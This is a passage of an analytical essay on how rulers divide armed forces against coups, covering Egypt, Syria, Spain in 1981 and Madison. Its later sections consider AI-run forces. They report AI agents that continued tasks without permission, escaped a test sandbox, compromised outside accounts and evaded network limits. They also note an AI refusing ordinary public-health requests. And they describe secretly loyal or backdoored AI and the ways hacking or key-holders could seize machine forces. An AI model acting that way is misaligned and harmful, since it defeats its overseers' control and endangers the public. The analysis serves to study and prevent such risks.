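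Dividing the forces might prevent defection, because a unit that defects has to fear those that remain. Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better?*, tested this on nonviolent uprisings from 1975 to 2006. Defection was least likely where the effective number of forces was about two, and more likely with either less or more division. Böhmelt and Pilster found the same pattern for coup attempts, and the explanation is similar. With many forces, each can leave defending the ruler to the others, and some take the chance to defect.

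Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) is less encouraging for rulers, finding that large-scale defection is more likely where they have used a broad range of coup-proofing measures. According to Dworschak, Dahl argues that counterbalancing creates grievances and makes troops harder to monitor. A ruler may therefore look secure for decades, then fall within weeks of the first big protests. The two studies measure different things, since a ruler could combine many precautions with only two strong forces, but in both, heavy coup-proofing does not guarantee obedience against crowds.

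Dworschak distinguishes dividing forces out of fear from dividing them so that each can specialise. He calls the second kind differentiation, and finds that it makes defection less likely. Soldiers dislike fighting for the losing side, and troops with suitable training and equipment are more confident of winning. Under President Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia had a well-funded army that trained together, and separate police to handle unrest. In 1978 and 1984 the army resented having to help suppress riots but obeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, favoured the police and distrusted the army, but still lost power when crowds filled the streets in January 2011.

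According to Peace Science Digest, an average country's estimated chance of defection in a given year of an opposition campaign falls from 76 per cent with minimal differentiation to 14 per cent with a moderate amount. At 76 per cent a year, only about 6 per cent of countries with minimal differentiation would get through a two-year campaign without a defection. The 76 per cent estimate seems too high, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. It is also hard to tell why a ruler created a force, and many militarised police forces both control crowds and balance the army.

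Protesters' behaviour also affects whether soldiers will shoot, because soldiers can more easily justify shooting at people who shoot at them. *Disaggregating Defection*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to cause large-scale disloyalty, but only of certain kinds. This may explain why earlier studies, which grouped all kinds together, got mixed results.

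### Egypt and Syria in 2011

In Egypt, the police fought the crowds for four days and gave up on 28 January 2011. President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army, which announced three days later that it would not use force against the people. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took power. In Syria, where large protests began in March, the army and the intelligence services fired on the crowds from the start. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the next two years, and some of them formed rebel units, but no whole brigade or division changed sides.

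The number of forces does not explain the difference well. Egypt had roughly 340,000 soldiers and 325,000 paramilitary police, which gives an effective number of almost exactly two, the level at which Lutscher expects the least defection. Egypt is a single exception and does not refute a statistical pattern, but it shows that a ruler can't rely on the pattern much.

Paine's argument fits better. Egypt's generals ran factories, owned land and commanded conscripts from the whole country. They could expect any successor to Mubarak to need them, and many disliked the prospect of his son Gamal succeeding him. In Syria, most senior officers were Alawites with personal ties to Bashar al-Assad, Hafez's son and president since 2000. They commanded the guard units around the capital, and a victory for the largely Sunni opposition could end their careers, and perhaps their lives. The government used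 these units for the worst of the repression and kept many Sunni conscripts in their barracks.

Egypt's army had not become the protesters' ally, even though people climbed on its tanks to celebrate. In July 2013 it removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, after enormous demonstrations against him. The following month the security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day. In each case the generals seem to have chosen what suited the army. The openDemocracy article *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* warns that protesters in Egypt had come to depend too much on the security forces.

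### Assad's fall

Syria's ethnic stacking kept the core of the army loyal, but there were too few Alawites to hold a country in revolt. By 2013 the army had lost perhaps half its strength. Assad raised local militias and brought in fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement allied with Iran. When he was losing ground again in 2015, the Russian air force intervened to save him. Brown and colleagues describe substitutes of this kind.

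On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed part of north-west Syria, began an offensive towards Aleppo. The city fell within three days and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December the rebels entered Damascus, and Assad fled to Moscow. No coup had removed a Syrian ruler since his father took power in 1970, but the guard units that had protected the Assad family for half a century hardly fought for the capital.

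Coup-proofing cannot explain why this happened in 2024. Syria's army was at least as divided and as dependent on Alawite officers in 2012, when the government survived much larger losses. By 2024 the government's foreign support had weakened. Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders that autumn, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Iran withdrew its men during the offensive. The Syrian pound had fallen from about 50 to the dollar before the war to around 15,000, so soldiers' pay was nearly worthless. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, the day before Hama fell. The rebels were also better trained than before and had their own drones.

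Afghanistan's army had collapsed just as quickly in August 2021. The United States had built it to fight the Taliban, not to protect a ruler from his officers, and it fell apart within weeks when American support ended. Losing foreign support can evidently destroy even an army that was not built to prevent coups.

Coup-proofing still contributed to Assad's defeat, because it was one reason he needed foreign protectors. It also gave him no defence against problems that affected every unit at once. By December 2024 soldiers throughout the army had worthless pay, had lost Russian and Iranian help, and could see on their phones that towns were falling. Each had reason to think that the others would not fight.

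The rebels had made surrender more attractive too. Their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to protect minorities, and his forces urged soldiers to desert. Many officers who had expected death or exile if Assad fell took off their uniforms and went home. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the new government's troops, fighters aligned with that government killed well over a thousand people in the coastal region, most of them Alawite civilians.

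## Dividing force to protect a ruler and dividing it to restrain one

The Assads divided their forces to stay in power, but people drafting constitutions have used division to limit what rulers can do. James Madison, later the fourth American president, noticed the resemblance in an October 1787 letter to Thomas Jefferson. He called divide and rule the "reprobated axiom of tyranny", but added that, with some qualifications, it was also the only policy by which a republic could be governed justly. He was thinking of citizens rather than soldiers, and hoped that a large country would contain too many interests for any majority to unite against the rest.

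The same division can also serve a different purpose over time. In *Building a New Imperial State*, Gailmard argues that the English Crown originally designed the separation of powers in America because governors in distant colonies were hard to control. The framers of the Constitution saw the separation as a protection for liberty.

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyse such cases with simple games. One is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, a hunter will go after the stag only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will too. Someone who would lose from their cooperation can prevent it by cutting off communication, bribing one of them or punishing those who cooperate. Posner and his co-authors apply the idea to empires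 and to the separation of powers, and find that division can make society better or worse off. Most people gain when colonels planning a coup against an elected government fail to cooperate, but lose when judges and legislators trying to stop a dictator fail to do so.

### How many forces have to obey

Suppose a ruler wants his forces to arrest the members of parliament, which the law forbids. He has three forces, and each has a 50 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. If the arrests need all three, perhaps because one controls the roads, another the parliament building and the third the prisons, he succeeds in 12.5 per cent of cases. If any one force could make the arrests alone, he fails only when all three refuse, so he succeeds in 87.5 per cent. With a single force, he would succeed in 50 per cent.

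For n forces that each obey with probability p, the chances are

pⁿ if the order needs all of them, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any one is enough.

Having several independent guard units helps a ruler under both formulas. The first also gives the chance that a coup against him succeeds, which falls as he adds units. The second applies to an order to fire on a crowd, which may need only one willing unit. The more units he has, the more likely he is to find one.

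In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him and brought in troops from other armies, which cleared the streets on the night of 3 to 4 June. A court-martial sent Xu to prison.

A ruler with enough forces to choose from can find one that will obey an unlawful order, even if most soldiers respect the law. If each force has a one in ten chance of obeying, independently of the others, his chance of finding one that will is 27 per cent with three forces and 65 per cent with ten.

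The calculation changes if the forces tend to make the same decision. The table uses three forces, a probability of 0.5 and the earlier assumption that a shared cause sometimes leads all three to the same decision.

| Forces that must obey | Independent | 40% chance of a shared cause | Deciding as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Any two | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one | 87.5% | 72.5% | 50% |

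If an order needs the consent of every force, citizens are safer when the forces decide independently. But if the ruler can choose among the forces, citizens are better protected when they all refuse together, as they might if all their officers learned the same law at the same academy. The figures are based on the assumption that a force that refuses only stands aside. If it would fight the force that obeys, the ruler has more reason to hesitate, but the country may end up in a civil war.

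Requiring joint consent also blocks some lawful orders. If each of three forces independently carries out a lawful order 95 per cent of the time, an order that needs all three fails about one time in seven. That may be tolerable for dissolving a parliament but not for repelling an invasion.

Most constitutions therefore leave the army whole and divide the authority over it. The American president commands the armed forces, but only Congress can raise an army, and it can fund it for no more than two years at a time. A president who wants to misuse the army for long needs Congress to keep paying for it, but he does not need its consent for each order. Dividing authority this way therefore does little to stop an unlawful act that takes one night.

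Rules of joint consent also differ in whom they restrain. Two officers in an American missile crew have to turn their keys together, so neither can launch a missile alone. This protects the country from a disloyal or deranged officer, but it doesn't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement.

### Madison's half a million militiamen

Opponents of the American Constitution feared that the new federal government would build an army and use it to crush the states. Madison answered them in *The Federalist 46*, a newspaper essay of January 1788. He thought the danger far-fetched, since voters would have to elect traitors for years without noticing, but accepted it for the sake of argument. He wrote that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, which for the United States meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. A militia of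 nearly half a million would oppose them.

Besides numbers, Madison relied on the states' ability to organise resistance, since they appointed the militia's officers and had the people's loyalty. He expected resistance to begin without fighting, with people refusing to cooperate with federal officers and state legislatures obstructing them. If the federal government persisted, the states would write to one another, agree on a plan and eventually fight together, as they had against Britain.

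If the thirteen militias had been equal in size and the army had numbered 30,000, the effective number of forces would have been about 14, roughly three times the highest figure in the data of Böhmelt and his colleagues. Those data leave out most reservists, so they would not include a part-time militia. But someone who counted the militias and knew nothing else about the country might conclude that the American president was very afraid of his generals.

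Madison's plan required militias that could defeat the army, not militias whose consent the army needed, so it is closer to a ruler's guard than to a rule of joint consent. He may have been too optimistic about the militias' strength. In August 1814, when he was president, British regulars routed a larger American force, most of it militia, at Bladensburg and then burned the public buildings in Washington.

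The militias were also less independent than his essay suggests. The Constitution let the states appoint the officers and train the men, but it let Congress organise and arm the militia and gave the president command of any part of it called into federal service. In *Federalist 29*, Alexander Hamilton defended central regulation of the militia, and central command during insurrections and invasions, as part of the common defence. A president who feared a state's militia could therefore try to take command of it.

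### Who appoints, who pays and who may refuse

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison set out the conditions under which one part of a government can check another. He was writing about the legislature, executive and courts, but his conditions also help distinguish a ruler's rival guards from forces that restrain him.

| | A ruler's rival guards | Forces that restrain a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the commanders | The ruler | Several authorities, none of which controls the others |
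| Whom the commanders may talk to | Mainly the ruler | One another |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Treated as disloyalty | Lawful, and sometimes a duty |
| Whose misconduct the division resists | The army's and the other guards' | The ruler's |

Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own", so he thought its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others and should not control their pay. If the legislature could cut the judges' salaries, he argued, their independence in other matters would be in name only. He accepted that other officials might choose the judges, partly because the work needs special qualifications and partly because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him.

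A ruler wants guard commanders to depend on him and not on the army, so he keeps the power to dismiss them. If he gave them permanent posts, as Madison wanted for judges, he would have to fear them as well as the army's generals.

Neither Madison nor the rulers rely on good character. Madison wanted "opposite and rival interests" to make up for a lack of better motives, so that an ambitious official would defend his office's rights because his own importance depended on them. The officers of a ruler's guard likewise defend him because a new government might disband the guard. Self-interest makes both kinds of division work, but it leads officials to protect whatever their positions depend on, whether that is a constitution or a ruler.

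Whether divided forces should be able to communicate depends on what the division is meant to prevent. Rulers keep commanders apart to prevent plots, but Madison's states had to communicate because a central army could otherwise defeat them one at a time. He warned Jefferson that people in too large a country might find it too hard to unite against their rulers. But the states could also use this freedom for other ends, as they did in the winter of 1860 to 1861, when Southern states sent commissioners to one another to urge secession. Their militias helped form the army that fought to preserve slavery.

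Refusing an order takes less courage when the law allows it. An officer who may legally refuse can still lose his career, but he can explain his refusal to his men and expect some colleagues to refuse too. Spain's military code of 1978 released soldiers from any duty to obey plainly criminal orders, and specifically mentioned crimes against the constitution. German law goes further and forbids a soldier to carry out an order if doing so would be a crime.

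Madison expected the states to refuse but did not say whether the law would allow it. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over militia for the war with Britain because they denied that there was an emergency of the kind the Constitution required. The Supreme Court ruled in 1827 that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. The ruling made such refusals much harder to defend in law and weakened the check Madison had described.

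A force that can resist a central government can also do wrong itself. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard, the successor to its militia, to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had opened to them. President Eisenhower took the Guard under federal command and sent army paratroopers to escort the students. The central army was protecting some of the people from a state, the reverse of Madison's essay, in which the states protect the people from the central army. Soldiers cannot tell which side is right from how armed force is divided, and in this case a court had decided the question.

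### Guards and gendarmes in democracies

Pilster and Böhmelt (2012) argue in *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?* that democracies have less use for counterbalancing than dictatorships. They treat the government as a principal that delegates a task to an agent, the army. In their account, an elected leader is usually protected because many people would refuse to serve a junta, and he can expect to survive losing office. He therefore has less reason to guard against a coup by weakening an army he may need in a war.

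Böhmelt and colleagues report that the 2012 study, which used data from 1975 to 1999, did find less division in democracies. Their own results suggest that becoming more democratic may not make a country merge its forces. They compare each country with itself over time, and the estimated effect of democracy is close to zero. Moving from one end of their 20-point democracy scale to the other would change a country's effective number of forces by about 0.01 in the first year and 0.05 in the long run. Few countries change that much, so the estimate is imprecise. But it fits the way armed organisations outlast the governments that create them. A new democracy often inherits a dictator's gendarmerie and still needs a force to police the countryside.

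France, Italy and Spain all have large militarised police forces, or gendarmeries. A gendarmerie can keep order in remote areas and control crowds so that the army doesn't have to. It may also make a coup harder, even if nobody created it for that purpose.

A presidential guard can protect an elected president as well as a dictator. In April 2002 military commanders removed Venezuela's elected president, Hugo Chávez, after a protest march in Caracas ended in shooting. The businessman who took his place dissolved the national assembly and the Supreme Court. On 13 April, as crowds demanded Chávez's return, the presidential guard retook the palace, and army units elsewhere declared their support for him. He was back in office within two days of his removal.

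The guard had defended an election result against a group that had abolished the other branches of government. But in the following years Chávez enlarged the Supreme Court, filled it with allies, and built a militia that answered directly to him. A force loyal to the president will protect him from a coup while he respects the constitution, and may keep protecting him after he stops. To tell which purpose a guard serves, one has to know what its commander would do if the president lost an election and refused to leave.

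### Spain in 1981

Shortly after six in the evening on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led members of Spain's Civil Guard into parliament, where the deputies were voting on a new prime minister. The journalist Horowitz's *España desclasifica los archivos del golpe de Estado fallido de 1981* puts their number at more than 150, and other accounts at about 200. The guardsmen fired into the ceiling and took the cabinet and nearly all the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks and about 1,800 men into the streets. Spain had been a dictatorship under Francisco Franco until his death in 1975, and the plotters wanted to end its new democracy.

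The Civil Guard is a militarised police force, which might be expected to stop an army coup. In July 1936, guardsmen in Barcelona stayed loyal to the elected government and helped to defeat the army's rising, although many of their colleagues elsewhere joined it. The force divided again in 1981, though far less evenly, and most guardsmen took no part in the coup. Its director went to parliament and told Tejero to give up, but Tejero refused.

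Police surrounded the parliament but did not storm it. A document that the Spanish government declassified in February 2026 contains an estimate that an assault would kill 80 to 110 people, according to The Leader's *Spain releases 23-F coup files as coup leader dies, 45 years on* (2026). The loyal forces could easily have beaten Tejero's men, but the risk to the hostages deterred an attack, as it did in Niger in 2023.

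De las Heras (2026) reports in *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights* that the plotters' soldiers had also occupied the national broadcaster that evening, with orders to fire the first shot in the air and the second to hit. But they soon left, and in the early hours of 24 February King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and told the armed forces to reject the coup. Minutes later he told Milans del Bosch by telephone that any coup would be "against the King", and ordered him to withdraw his troops. According to Horowitz, the king added that anyone who rebelled would be responsible for a new civil war. Tejero surrendered around midday, after 17 or 18 hours.

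The intelligence service, CESID, was divided too. An internal report found that at least six of its officers had known of the coup or helped plan or carry it out, according to Antena 3's *Pedro Sanchez a desecretizat documente despre un puci învăluit în mister*. Agents used the service's transmitters and vehicles to support Tejero, and the service later altered records to mislead investigators. All six lost their posts, but prosecutors charged only two, and a court convicted one. In 1985 the same service uncovered another plot against the government before the plotters could act.

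In 1981 Spain's organisation chart gave little indication of who would resist the coup, because the army, the Civil Guard and the intelligence service all contained both plotters and loyal men. It mattered more that the plotters had captured the cabinet and the parliament but not the king, the formal commander-in-chief, who was in his palace outside Madrid. This resembles what Madison called a "double security", in which a second authority can act when someone has seized the first.

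Some historians suspect that the king knew something of the coup beforehand, because one of the organisers, General Alfonso Armada, was his old friend and former head of household. The released files suggest that the king opposed the coup, though historians think the most compromising documents were probably destroyed soon afterwards.

The king's influence also made the officers' decisions highly correlated. Many of them had served Franco for decades and obeyed Juan Carlos because Franco had chosen him as his successor. General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci kept the army's units in Madrid out of the coup. He reportedly told the defence minister later that he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to, and that he would have attacked parliament if the king had ordered that.

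## Whether automated forces would remove the need to divide

During the Spanish coup of 1981, King Juan Carlos could order his generals to stay out of it, but he could not know in advance which of them would obey. Rulers divide their forces because of this kind of doubt. A ruler whose soldiers were machines that obeyed only him might have no such doubt, and so no use for rival guards. The argument has four steps:

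1. A ruler divides his forces because soldiers can refuse his orders or conspire against him.
2. AI-controlled weapons and robots could do the soldiers' work.
3. Engineers could build these machines to obey one person, and they would then neither refuse nor conspire.
4. The ruler would gain nothing by dividing them, and his army would fight better if he stopped.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case for the second and third steps in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how to prevent such coups. They have in mind future AI that would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons and planning strategy, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Such systems could have singular loyalty, meaning they would obey one person or a small group over laws and institutions. A ruler has to earn a soldier's loyalty and keep rewarding it, but he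 would not have to do either with a machine. Once in power, he could also replace the people who had helped him get there.

Forethought gives several reasons why a state might build machines that obey the head of state even if nobody was planning a coup. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that weapons obey him. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, for example in a constitutional crisis where the authorities disagree about what is legal. A country that fears war may deploy weapons before anyone has settled such questions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and the robots end up carrying out some illegal orders.

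### Fewer people to trust

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the political scientist Michael Horowitz considered autocracies and the Islamic State as well as democracies, and warned that a debate about rich democracies alone may miss important trends. Autocrats have a special reason to want weapons that need few people, because they can trust few people.

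Earlier technology increased the number of people rulers needed. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, describes how industrial technology let states mobilise whole societies for war. Automation could let rulers manage with fewer people. By Quinlivan's figures, Syria's Alawites could supply at most 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants, while holding down a rebellious country may take 20 per 1,000. If machines let each man do the work of one and a half men, the Alawites would be enough. Saddam Hussein's tribe could supply only about 0.14 per 1,000, so each of its men would have to do the work of about 140.

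These figures must include everyone the machines depend on. If a machine replaces ten riflemen but needs eight technicians from outside the trusted group, the ruler still has eight people to worry about.

### How far armed forces are automated

Armed forces in 2026 still depend on people at almost every stage. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, described the weapons used in Ukraine as partially autonomous in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He was explaining why his company would not supply AI for such weapons, so he had an interest in stressing their faults. The American military had the opposite interest, but it also said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI tools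 in its conflict with Iran (Fox News, 2026).

AI has made more progress in headquarters work. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American military's uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Planning software could matter in a coup even though it cannot physically hold a palace. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup already has the military's support. These messages would serve the same purpose as the broadcasts that Singh describes.

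Unmanned aircraft can need large crews. In the early 2010s the US Air Force said it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. At the Predator's rate, all 2,800 or so young men of Saddam's tribe could have kept only 16 drones flying. Small drones need far fewer people each, but they usually still need a pilot. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, President Zelensky said it had used 117 drones and 117 operators.

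Drones also depend on communications. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's forces rely on, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the outage had affected the entire front. Drones that navigate on their own depend less on communications, but someone still has to arm, launch and repair them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. If he is right, automation will reach different parts of an army at different times, and rulers will command a mix of soldiers and machines for years.

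### Who could still stop or seize the machines

Even a force without soldiers would need people to build and run it. The table lists the main groups. A key-holder is someone who holds the secret codes that prove to a machine that an order is genuine.

| People | How they could stop the force | How they could seize it | When the ruler needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train the machines to refuse certain orders | Train them to obey someone else | Before delivery |
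| Those who issue updates | Withhold repairs and improvements | Install altered software | Every few weeks or months |
| Key-holders | Refuse to approve an order | Issue orders of their own | For every order |
| Maintainers | Leave machines unarmed or uncharged | Capture machines in the depot | Every day |
| Network operators | Cut the link | Send false information or, with the keys, false orders | Whenever the machines need a link |

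A developer who objects to a coup may be unable to stop it, because he finished his work years earlier. A maintainer can still refuse to work on the day of the coup, but he can disable only the machines he can reach. The ruler can prepare for refusal and sabotage by replacing technicians whose loyalty he doubts and storing spare parts. Keeping a reserve army in case soldiers refused would be much harder.

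The guardianship dilemma therefore remains, but it involves fewer people. Fifty technicians are easier to watch and pay well than 50,000 soldiers, and even a small clan could supply them if it has the skills. But each technician is more dangerous than a colonel. A colonel who turns against the ruler controls one regiment and has to persuade other officers to join him or stand aside, while a technician with the right codes might take over every machine at once without persuading anyone.

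Suppose ten people hold codes that can command the whole force, and each has a 1 per cent chance of betraying the ruler in any year, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of at least one betrayal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent a year. If every order requires two of them, the chance that at least two betray him in the same year is about 0.4 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. The ruler would have good reason to require two codes, but he would then be dividing control again, this time among technicians.

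A ruler could keep the only code for commanding the machines himself. But then the machines would have no commander if he died or lost the code, and plotters who captured him might force him to use it. According to Matthews, presidential guards help rulers mainly by preventing their capture. That protection would matter even more if capturing the ruler also gave plotters control of his army.

Forethought argues that an outsider with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also disable some machines and take control of others. If one company's AI designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, many of them might share the same flaw.

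### Loyal to someone else

A developer could also betray the ruler without doing anything visible on the day of the coup. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or institution it is supposed to obey. In Forethought's account, the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company. He first replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually an army buys weapons built by these systems. The weapons pass the army's tests and serve normally until he tells them to seize power.

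The army's inspectors would arrive too late to see secret loyalties being built into the machines, because that would have happened inside a company years earlier. They might also have weaker AI than the company. The ruler could lose a warning sign too, because a secretly loyal machine does not need to hold the late meetings that might give away a guard commander.

Experiments show that AI systems can hide such behaviour. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained a language model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had trained it in deliberately, and responding to a stated year is much simpler than recognising the right moment for a coup. Forethought concedes that such deceptions are currently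 basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult today to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

Whether detection will keep up depends partly on how much access investigators have to the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only use the model from outside failed. A ruler who buys weapons from a company that keeps its methods secret would have only the outside access that the fourth team had.

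A ruler who fears that his machines are secretly loyal to someone else can buy a second set from a different developer to guard against the first, as Saddam Hussein formed the Special Republican Guard to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

### When a supplier refuses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case so far of a developer refusing to let a military use its AI for certain purposes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

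At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out.

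Two courts then ruled in opposite ways on similar exclusions of Anthropic under different laws. In August a judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its opinions. The government had argued that the company's limits could disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other exclusion. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

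Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed several earlier rulings that had favoured the executive.

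The California case also shows that a supplier may have little control over a model after delivery. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted similar evidence from Anthropic, which the government did not rebut. The company cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter, update or shut down a deployed model. Each new version is a separate model that replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which are only contract terms.

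A supplier like this can therefore refuse to sell, or train its model to refuse, but it cannot stop an operation that has begun. Training can also have effects that customers do not expect. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Such a refusal would be much more serious for a ruler if it came from an automated palace guard.

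The government also had ways around Anthropic's refusal. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and Google was close to one, according to Common Dreams. If a government needs only one of four suppliers, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, it has a 94 per cent chance of finding a willing one. Buying from several companies may protect a state from a secret loyalty in one company's product, but it also makes each company easier to replace when it refuses. The Pentagon also did not have to replace Claude at once, and was still using it to support bombing in Iran a month after the ban, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports.

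The case is a poor example of resistance to a tyrant. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance, according to DW, and objected to a private company limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. But a ruler planning something unlawful would face the same obstacle and have the same ways around it.

### Machines that exceed their orders

The third step of the argument assumes that engineers can make machines do what one person wants. Recent tests of AI models give reason to doubt that engineers can do this reliably yet. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

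In the tests, Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also got better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make a system persist through obstacles and also stay within its limits.

A ruler would face the same trade-off with an automated palace guard. If the machines stop whenever they cannot verify that they are authorized to act, plotters may get past them by creating confusion. If they keep operating without that verification, they may fire on a loyal regiment that has come to help.

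Machines that persist with a task can also do damage far outside their assigned area. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were trying to complete an assignment in a cybersecurity test when they escaped from it, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ruler's machines might likewise break one of his orders to carry out another.

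Human supervisors may also react too slowly, since a coup can be nearly over in two and a half hours. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to work offline during training, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours before it was stopped, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

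All of this evidence comes from software agents, and mostly from tests designed to expose faults. A weapon with a narrower task, such as shooting at anything that enters a courtyard, may be much more predictable. OpenAI found Astra's faults before releasing it, and engineers may learn to correct them. But for now, a ruler could not count on a general-purpose AI system to do exactly what he ordered, even if its developers were honest.

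### A few battalions may be enough

A ruler can change the balance of power by automating only part of his army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, at most a few thousand soldiers, when those troops could keep other forces from intervening. If a few thousand machines could do the same, the number of people in the rest of the army would matter much less.

Under the earlier formulas, adding one obedient unit could greatly reduce a coup's chance of success. In the example of three human units with a 40 per cent chance of a shared cause, the coup succeeded in 27.5 per cent of cases. Suppose the ruler adds a machine guard that can stop the coup by itself and fails one time in twenty, for reasons unrelated to the soldiers' grievances. The plotters' chance of success then falls to about 1.4 per cent. The machines would be especially useful to the ruler because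 unpaid wages and old school friendships do not affect them.

The danger to everyone else also rises early, because a single machine unit that always obeys gives a ruler a force that will carry out an unlawful order. Without one, a ruler whose soldiers mostly respect the law has to search for such a force, and he may not find it.

A willing force can still lose. A machine guard could lose to the rest of the army, as Burkina Faso's presidential guard did in 2015. Human soldiers might resist a machine guard more readily than a human one, since the officers Singh studied did not want to fire on fellow soldiers but would not mind firing on robots. Machines also would not desert when their side began to lose, so the fighting could last longer.

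A ruler who keeps a human army beside his machine guard is still dividing his forces. The guard is a counterweight, and the army is likely to see it as one. Officers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to attack while they still command troops. De Bruin found that armies sometimes do this when a ruler creates a new force. But automation may provoke officers less than a new palace regiment would, because the ruler can present it as preparation for war. Forethought expects military competition to push states towards automation in any case, so officers may find it hard to tell whether the machines are meant to fight a foreign enemy or to guard against them.

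## Whether automated forces could be divided more easily

A ruler with a machine guard and a human army has two forces, but he could also divide the machines. Dividing soldiers takes years and may anger the army, whereas he could divide machines by changing the software settings that determine whose orders each one accepts.

### Keys, areas and signatures

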